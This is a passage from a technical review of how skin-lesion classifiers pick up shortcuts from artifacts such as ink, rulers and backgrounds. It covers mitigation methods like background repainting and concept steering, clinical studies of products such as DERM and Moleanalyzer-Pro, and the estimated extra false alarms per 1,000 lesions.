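*CAMEO* applies a similar idea to the whole background. It outlines the lesion using a heat map, then repaints everything else as textured skin in one of six tones, from very light to very dark. The researchers trained on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000, plus repainted copies of both. They then repainted the backgrounds of the test pictures and measured how much accuracy dropped.

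Over five runs, the average drop was 8.2 points with ordinary training and 2.1 points with repainting. In a separate test, altering only the background tone changed 19.8% of the predictions of the network with ordinary training and 5.4% of those of the network trained with repainting. The two networks were about equally accurate on unaltered images.

The result did not depend on realistic skin tones, as random backgrounds in other colours did equally well (81.6% accuracy on the repainted test pictures, against 81.0%). A flat, untextured background, used in an earlier version, gave only 56.4%, and the researchers concluded that the flat colour had become a new shortcut. Repainting only the melanomas, to make up for their small number, made repainted skin itself a sign of melanoma. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures was then 79.5%, compared with 83.6% when both groups had repainted copies.

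They also tried unlearning, using a head that predicted the brightness of each picture's border. That network scored 73.4% on the repainted pictures, no better than the 74.5% average for ordinary training.

The repainted test pictures resemble the repainted training pictures and were made with the same kind of mask, so the large gain could come partly from familiarity with synthetic skin. On 100 real pictures of darker skin, repainting raised accuracy only from 64% to 66%. On the 63 that most resembled the training data, the network trained with repainting got one fewer picture right, and its AUC was 0.676, against 0.796 without repainting. A network trained on all the HAM10000 training pictures, without balancing or repainting, got 82% of the 100 right. *CAMEO* reports results separately for the 63 because it considers it unfair to judge a model on pictures unlike its training data. That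 may be a fair way to compare training methods, but patients whose pictures are unlike the training data also need correct diagnoses.

### Penalising explanations and editing features

An explanation penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows when the network's heat map responds to a marked region:

total = L_diagnosis + λ × Σ m × a²

The sum runs over the pixels, a is the heat map's estimate of how strongly a pixel affected the score, and m is 1 for artifact pixels and 0 elsewhere. If an image has a coloured patch beside a mole, the network can lower the penalty by making its score less sensitive to the patch.

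The method needs an outline of each artifact, which takes more work than recording its presence, though published artifact masks for ISIC 2019 would help. It also depends on the heat map, and gradient maps work poorly for scores near the ends of the scale, as with the inked nevi. If a patch pushed a score almost to 0, the penalty could be close to zero even though the patch caused the score. Calculating the map from the log-odds would reduce this problem. The maps can also be unstable. When *CAMEO* added noise too faint to see, the heat maps of about a quarter of the 3,000 training pictures it checked changed substantially.

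Concept steering changes the features of a network that has already finished training. Researchers take an artifact's direction v, found with one of the concept-vector methods described earlier, and remove it from every picture's features h:

new h = h − (v · h) v

The classifier does not change, so it can't learn a replacement shortcut. But the same subtraction applies to pictures without the artifact. If their average value along v isn't zero, the edit moves them too, which is one way steering can harm clean pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured this harm on ISIC, as described earlier. The smallest average change in accuracy, 0.7 points, came from a method that first breaks the features into many sparse components. The largest, 12.9 points, came from using the direction in which pictures varied most.

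These ISIC results don't show whether steering reduced the classifier's reliance on artifacts, because that requires pictures of the same lesion with and without the artifact. Zaigrajew and colleagues had such pairs only for everyday photographs with added watermarks or distortions. In two watermark tests, a support vector machine detected the watermark well, but removing the direction it learned left 39% and 69% of the damage in place. LAT, which calculates its direction from matched pairs, left only 4% and 15%. On ISIC, where LAT had to use random pairs, it detected artifacts poorly (an AUC of 0.63) and changed accuracy on clean pictures by 10 points. Pasting rulers onto ISIC pictures would create matched pairs, both for LAT and for measuring how much of the ruler's effect steering removes.

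### Artifacts that nobody targeted

Suppressing one artifact can make another more useful to a network. Suppose rulers appear on 30% of melanomas and 5% of nevi, and surgeons put ink on half of the lesions that have a ruler and on no others. Once the network has detected a ruler, ink gives it no more information about the diagnosis, because ink is equally common on melanomas and nevi with rulers. If rulers are then added at random to half of the pictures that lack one, ink appears on 23% of the melanomas and 5% of the nevi among pictures with a ruler, so it multiplies the odds of melanoma in that group by almost 5.

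Unlearning should be less prone to this problem. In the example, ink indicates that a ruler is present, so a head trained to detect rulers would use the ink, and the reversed correction would push the extractor to discard information about both.

Few experiments have checked for such a switch. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested their ink network on ink and their ruler network on rulers, and the targeted augmentation study also tested each network on the artifact it was trained against. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* comes closest, because it tested every network on pictures with five kinds of artifact inserted. It added 15,000 synthetic malignant pictures to the real training data, made either by a generator trained only on malignant pictures or by one trained on both diagnoses. The table gives the average number of predictions that changed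 among about 7,500 test pictures.

| Inserted artifact | Real pictures only | Malignant-only generator | Generator for both diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 129 | 59 | 223 |
| Rulers | 81 | 81 | 79 |
| Dense hair | 109 | 122 | 439 |
| Regular hair | 27 | 28 | 74 |
| Short hair | 77 | 54 | 180 |

With the malignant-only generator, the effect of frames fell by more than half, while the effects of rulers and regular hair stayed the same and that of dense hair rose slightly. The other generator made the network more sensitive to frames and to all three kinds of hair. The effects varied widely between individual frames and between individual rulers, so the smaller changes in the averages may not be meaningful.

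Both generators exaggerated the existing link between frames and malignancy, putting frames on 37% to 38% of synthetic malignant pictures, compared with 25% of real ones. Under the odds rule, the network's response to frames should have grown in both cases, but it grew in only one. The thousands of extra malignant pictures without frames may have helped the network learn more from the lesions themselves.

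The synthetic pictures could also have created a link between pen marks and benign lesions. The study didn't add ink to its test pictures to check for this. Both generators drew pen marks on some benign lesions but on none of the malignant ones that the researchers examined. If 2.4% of the roughly 4,000 real malignant training pictures had ink, as in ISIC 2019, adding 15,000 synthetic ones without ink would lower that share to about 0.5%, while about 2.3% of the benign pictures would still have ink. Ink would then multiply the odds of melanoma by about 0.2, and a classifier that learned this link could lower a marked melanoma's score from 0.90 to 0.66.

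Methods that need no artifact labels might avoid some of these problems. At each training step, Representation Self-Challenging switches off the features that most affect the prediction, so the network has to learn from others. Its AUC of 0.59 on the trap set was hardly better than the 0.58 from ordinary training. Unlearning the camera needs only the image size, and it could suppress an unlabelled colour cast or lens shadow if the cue is correlated with image size. It would miss a ruler that one doctor uses but a colleague with the same camera doesn't.

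## Artifacts in current products, large pretrained models and clinical studies

Researchers have tried most of these training methods on their own networks, not on the products that clinics buy. Apart from the Heidelberg tests with ink, scale bars and dark corners, the evidence on those products comes from accuracy studies, instructions for use and regulators' documents, few of which were written with artifacts in mind.

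### Photographing the same lesion again

To judge an artifact's effect on a score, we need to know how much the score changes without one. In a 2026 poster, Zimmermann and colleagues measured this variation for Moleanalyzer-Pro, using 2,744 dermoscopic images of 385 lesions (311 benign, 74 malignant) from 233 patients in Heidelberg. They photographed each lesion repeatedly with a video dermatoscope, changing the zoom (30× or 40×) and rotating the image in steps of 90°. On the first image of each lesion, the network had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 87.8%.

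The malignancy score changed by an average of 0.102 between images of the same lesion, and the classification switched between benign and malignant 7.5% of the time. Repeated shots agreed best, but zoom and rotation made little difference. If the current version still scores most lesions close to 0 or 1, as the 2018 version seems to have done, the average probably combines many tiny changes with a few very large ones.

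Zimmermann and colleagues call this high robustness, partly because the intraclass correlation was 0.872, which means that about 87% of the variation in scores came from differences between lesions and 13% from differences between images of the same lesion. But the correlation depends on the mix of lesions. In a set with many obvious cancers and many obvious moles, scores spread over the whole scale, so the same amount of variation between images of a lesion gives a higher correlation.

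At the 7.5% rate, a second photograph would change about 8 calls among the 107 nevi of the ink study. Even if all 8 went from benign to malignant, they would explain only a fifth of the 41 extra false alarms, so taking a second photograph can't account for the ink result. The result for large dark corners is less clear. They added a net 15 false alarms among 173 benign lesions, or 8.7%, which is close to the 7.5%. But new photographs should raise scores about as often as they lower them, whereas the dark corners mostly raised them.

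The poster probably understates the variation in ordinary use, because one department took all the images under standardised conditions with one type of device. According to FotoFinder's mobile software instructions, *IFU skeen Software 1.0.2* (2024), users can also photograph lesions with a phone and a FotoFinder or DermLite lens and request a score from the same Moleanalyzer pro algorithms. The poster doesn't report any test with ink, rulers or dressings, so it is not evidence that the current version has stopped responding to them.

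### Clinical studies that avoided artifacts or didn't record them

A prospective study collects its images and scores as patients come in, so it should be a better guide to clinical use than a public archive. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, reviewed 11 such studies with more than 2,500 patients. AI systems averaged 80.9% sensitivity and 75.6% specificity, close to the dermatologists' 78.6% and 75.2%.

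The results behind those averages varied widely, with sensitivity from 16.4% to 100% and specificity from 37.4% to 98.3%. The AI figures are averages of ten sets of results from only five studies, and four of the ten come from one product, DERM. In nine of the 11 studies, the researchers had preselected the patients, for instance by including only lesions that already looked suspicious.

Only one study in the review measured how well dermatologists performed with AI support. The review gives their sensitivity as 91.9%, but its chart shows that they detected all 38 melanomas, which is a sensitivity of 100%. The 91.9% looks like the average of that figure and a specificity of 83.7%.

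The article doesn't mention ink, rulers or dressings, but it warns that image quality and differences between devices could make systems perform worse in clinics than in retrospective tests. Three of the studies it covers show how differently researchers treat artifacts when they collect images.

Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*) told dermatologists at eight German university hospitals to avoid known artifacts such as skin markings. They also excluded lesions near tattoos, because a tattoo can identify the patient. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023, *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*) tested the same algorithm in New York and New Jersey and stated no rule on ink or rulers. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023, *Real-world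 post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*) reported on DERM in two English hospital trusts. DERM's approved use excludes lesions obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. Some of that study's researchers work for Skin Analytics, which makes DERM.

| Study | System | Melanomas | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rule on artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinlein and colleagues | ADAE | 653 | 92.2% | 67.3% | Avoid skin markings; no identifying tattoos nearby |
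| Marchetti and colleagues | ADAE | 95 | 96.8% | 37.4% | None stated |
| Thomas and colleagues | DERM, version A | 173 | 95.0% and 97.0% | 58.8% and 63.2% | No lesions obscured by hair, tattoos or scars |
| Thomas and colleagues | DERM, version B | 76 | 100% at both trusts | 80.9% and 80.4% | Same |

The figures are for detecting melanoma. All three studies excluded previously biopsied lesions, which should have kept out most dressings. None breaks down its results by ink, rulers or dressings.

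ADAE is especially relevant because its training images are public. It won the 2020 ISIC challenge, and its developers trained it on the 2019 and 2020 challenge sets, so it could have learned the archive's links between artifacts and diagnoses. Four of its 18 models also receive the image size and the patient's age, sex and body site. Image size is a clue to a picture's source, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried to make networks unlearn it.

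Because the instructions in the German study were to avoid markings, its results are a fair estimate of ADAE's performance in clinics that follow the same rule. They don't show how ADAE performs when a doctor photographs a mole after drawing on it. The AUC was higher in the German study (0.898 with one image per lesion) than in the American one (0.857), but the studies differed in patients, cameras and lesions, so the difference isn't evidence that avoiding ink helped.

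Heinlein and colleagues also had doctors take six images of each lesion from different angles and averaged the scores. This should reduce the kind of random variation that the Heidelberg poster measured, but it wouldn't help with ink or a ruler that appears in all six images.

At one of the German hospitals, specificity was 33.3%, compared with 68.4% elsewhere, though the lower figure is based on only 27 lesions that weren't melanomas. Heinlein and colleagues suggest this was because the hospital's lesions were larger and less pigmented, and its patients were older and had lighter skin. They didn't compare the hospitals' images for artifacts such as hair or dark corners, which would have been worth ruling out as a cause.

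Marchetti and colleagues suggest that their prospective design may have reduced "Clever Hans bias", another name for shortcut learning. Testing on new patients may stop a shortcut from inflating the score, but it does not change how the network responds to the artifact. Researchers can attribute an error to the artifact only if they record which images contained it.

The ADAE study recorded sun damage around the lesion, which is the closest thing to a measurement of how a lesion's surroundings affect a classifier in the clinic. Specificity was 33.3% for lesions on sun-damaged skin and 60.3% for other lesions. Melanoma was also about twice as common on sun-damaged skin (16.9% against 8.2%), so ADAE may be giving too much weight to a legitimate sign of risk. Specificity was also lower for older patients and for lesions on the head, and either could explain part of the gap.

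Two trained people examined every image to label sun damage. They could have recorded ink and rulers at the same time, and others still can, because the study's images are in the public ISIC archive.

Good overall results don't rule out a problem with a rare artifact. DERM's version B labelled all 76 melanomas correctly, but if ink appeared on 2.5% of them, as it does in the 2019 ISIC images, only about two had any. Getting two right is almost no evidence of how the product handles ink. At the same rate, the study by Marchetti and colleagues would include two or three inked melanomas. A paired test with 100 inked lesions would be far more informative about the effect of ink than a clinical study with thousands of lesions and no record of which were inked.

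### What makers tell users and regulators ask

The artifacts mentioned in makers' instructions are mostly hair, tattoos and scars. DERM's exclusion list covers lesions obscured by any of these but doesn't mention ink, rulers or dressings. At the two English trusts, photographers and healthcare assistants decided which lesions qualified. A lesion they excluded stayed on the urgent pathway for a hospital dermatologist to assess, so excluding a lesion out of caution took up specialist time but didn't put the patient at risk.

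Skinive, which makes a skin-scanning phone app, tells users not to scan a lesion if the area around it contains foreign objects, such as tattoos, creams or hair, because they may interfere with image recognition. Rulers and plasters would seem to count too. Skinive asks users of its professional version for an image without too much hair, shadow or other foreign objects, and says the app then checks whether the image is good enough. If that check covers only blur and lighting, it would accept a sharp, well-lit photograph of a mole circled in blue ink, and the only safeguard may be the user noticing the ink.

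DermaSensor's *Device label* states that the maker has not tested the device on scars, tattoos, sunburned skin or dense hair. The device uses spectroscopy, which analyses light returning from the skin, rather than classifying photographs, so a ruler at the edge of a frame is not a concern. The label's wording is still a useful example because it distinguishes untested conditions from those in which a product is known to fail.

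Regulators' public documents deal more with how risky a device is and who may use it. In Europe and the UK, makers of the lowest-risk devices (class I) certify their own products, while class IIa devices need an outside assessment. *Regulatory information* from NICE, which advises the English health service on new technologies, lists DERM as class IIa and version 3.4 of Moleanalyzer pro as class I. It adds that the UK regulator, the MHRA, knew of no safety issues but thought the European marks of Moleanalyzer pro and the phone app SkinVision might not be sufficient. The Heidelberg poster describes Moleanalyzer pro as class IIa, so its status has since changed.

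The US Food and Drug Administration classified DermaSensor in January 2024. FDA's *DEN230008* (2024) defines this type of device as a second read for physicians who are not trained in diagnosing skin cancer and have already found a suspicious lesion. The device is not meant to be used alone for diagnosis. These limits on use reduce the harm an error can do, whatever its cause.

Regulators also require makers to monitor a device after sale, but according to Thomas and colleagues, neither the British nor the American regulator specifies what data to collect, how often, or how to analyse it. Makers can therefore decide whether to record which images contain ink or rulers.

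Skin Analytics investigates every cancer that DERM misses. Three dermatologists and an AI expert review the case, and they may find that the lesion should have been excluded, that another technical factor was involved, that the presentation was unusual or that the AI was at fault. This process could catch an artifact that lowers scores, but not one that raises them, as ink and scale bars did in the Heidelberg tests, because the result is a false alarm rather than a missed cancer. Thomas and colleagues say the process could be extended to common false positives, which would cover many of these cases.

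### Close-up photographs that kept the ink

Most clinical photographs are taken without a dermoscope and can show more of the surrounding skin and anything on it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the 2021 Gothenburg study, kept inked images but rotated and cropped its 1,551 photographs to exclude rulers where possible.

The researchers said they didn't believe doctors had outlined invasive melanomas in ink more often than early ones, which are confined to the outer skin, but they didn't report a count. Their network separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.81 for seven dermatologists, so any help it got from the ink wasn't enough to match people who knew to ignore it.

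The belief is easy to check because the study published all 300 test images, of 142 invasive and 158 early melanomas, so anyone could count the marked images in each group. If the shares differed greatly, even the 0.72 would be too high. Equal shares would support the decision to keep the images, though the rulers that cropping couldn't remove would also need to be counted in each group.

### Foundation models

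A foundation model is a large network trained on a very broad collection of data, then adapted to particular tasks. Some hope that such models will rely less on the quirks of any one archive. Anriot and colleagues recently published a test of PanDerm, a foundation model for skin images, in *JAMA Dermatology*. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, 652 physicians took a standardised test drawn from 1,117 clinical cases between 2023 and 2025, and the model answered the same kind of question.

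McNulty (2026) reports that PanDerm chose the right diagnosis from the image alone in 72.2% of cases, compared with 56.7% for an older CNN and 74.2% for physicians with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy. On the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant, PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and recognised 94% to 97% of benign lesions, which implies that it caught only about 70% of malignant ones.

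These are overall accuracies, so they can't show whether a ruler or an ink mark would change PanDerm's answer. A gain of 15 points over an older CNN could come from better recognition of disease, with the response to ink unchanged. An artifact that lowered scores would reduce the already low sensitivity.

Broad training also does not necessarily remove information about artifacts from a model's features. Zaigrajew and colleagues could detect four artifacts from the features of DINOv2, so adapting such a model to skin cancer on an archive where artifacts correlate with diagnosis could create a shortcut.

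The direct test would be easy, because the clean and inked Heidelberg images that Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei reused would also work for PanDerm or for a general vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image. Researchers would need to ask the vision-language model each question more than once about the clean image, because its answer may vary even when the image doesn't.

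### Extra flags per 1,000 lesions

To estimate the effect of an artifact, suppose a clinic examines 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. That rate lies between two observed ones. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022) found 5 melanomas per 1,000 lesions in photographs of nearly every sizeable mole on high-risk patients. Among lesions that DERM assessed after urgent referral, the rate was 29 per 1,000.

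At the poster's specificity of 87.8%, Moleanalyzer-Pro would flag about 120 of the 980 benign lesions on clean images. If an artifact lowered specificity by as much as it did in the paired tests (38.3 percentage points for ink, 87.9 for the worst scale bar and 8.7 for large dark corners), the number of extra flags would depend on how many of the benign images contained it.

| Share of benign images with the artifact | Extra flags: ink | Extra flags: worst scale bar | Extra flags: large dark corners |
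|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9 | 22 | 2 |
| 10% | 38 | 86 | 8 |
| 50% | 188 | 430 | 42 |

If 10% of the images had ink markings, for example, the clinic would have 158 false alarms instead of 120. The product would still detect about 18 of the 20 melanomas, so the share of flagged cases that were melanomas would fall from 13% to 10%.

The fall in specificity is the least certain number in this example because it comes from earlier versions of the product. The baseline is also uncertain. When Jahn and colleagues used the same maker's system on 1,204 lesions, it flagged only 47, or 39 per 1,000, probably because most of those moles were unremarkable. A lower baseline wouldn't eliminate the extra flags, though, since ink makes the network flag lesions it would otherwise have cleared.

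The harm an extra flag does depends on who receives it. For doctors who would biopsy any lesion with at least a 5% chance of melanoma, Marchetti and colleagues consider missing one melanoma as bad as 19 unnecessary biopsies. If every flag led to a biopsy, the 38 extra flags would do as much harm as missing two melanomas. But experienced doctors often overrule the software. In the study by Jahn and colleagues, dermatologists who saw the AI scores switched to excision for only three lesions, all of them benign.

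In a triage service, a flag has a more predictable effect. Patients whom DERM flags stay on the urgent pathway, so 38 extra flags would mean up to 38 more reviews by a hospital dermatologist, who would decide whether to do a biopsy.

An artifact that lowered scores would harm patients whom the software wrongly clears, and coloured patches have lowered scores in research networks. At the two English trusts, a dermatologist checked all 3,344 cases that DERM had marked for discharge and overturned 1,317 of them, which caught 12 skin cancers, all missed by version A. Thomas and colleagues argue that the results justify dropping this second read for low-risk lesions. Version B had no cancers among its 1,783 discharge cases, which supports their argument for ordinary images. But that is weak evidence about an artifact that appears in one image in a hundred, and the second reader is the person most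 likely to notice such an artifact.
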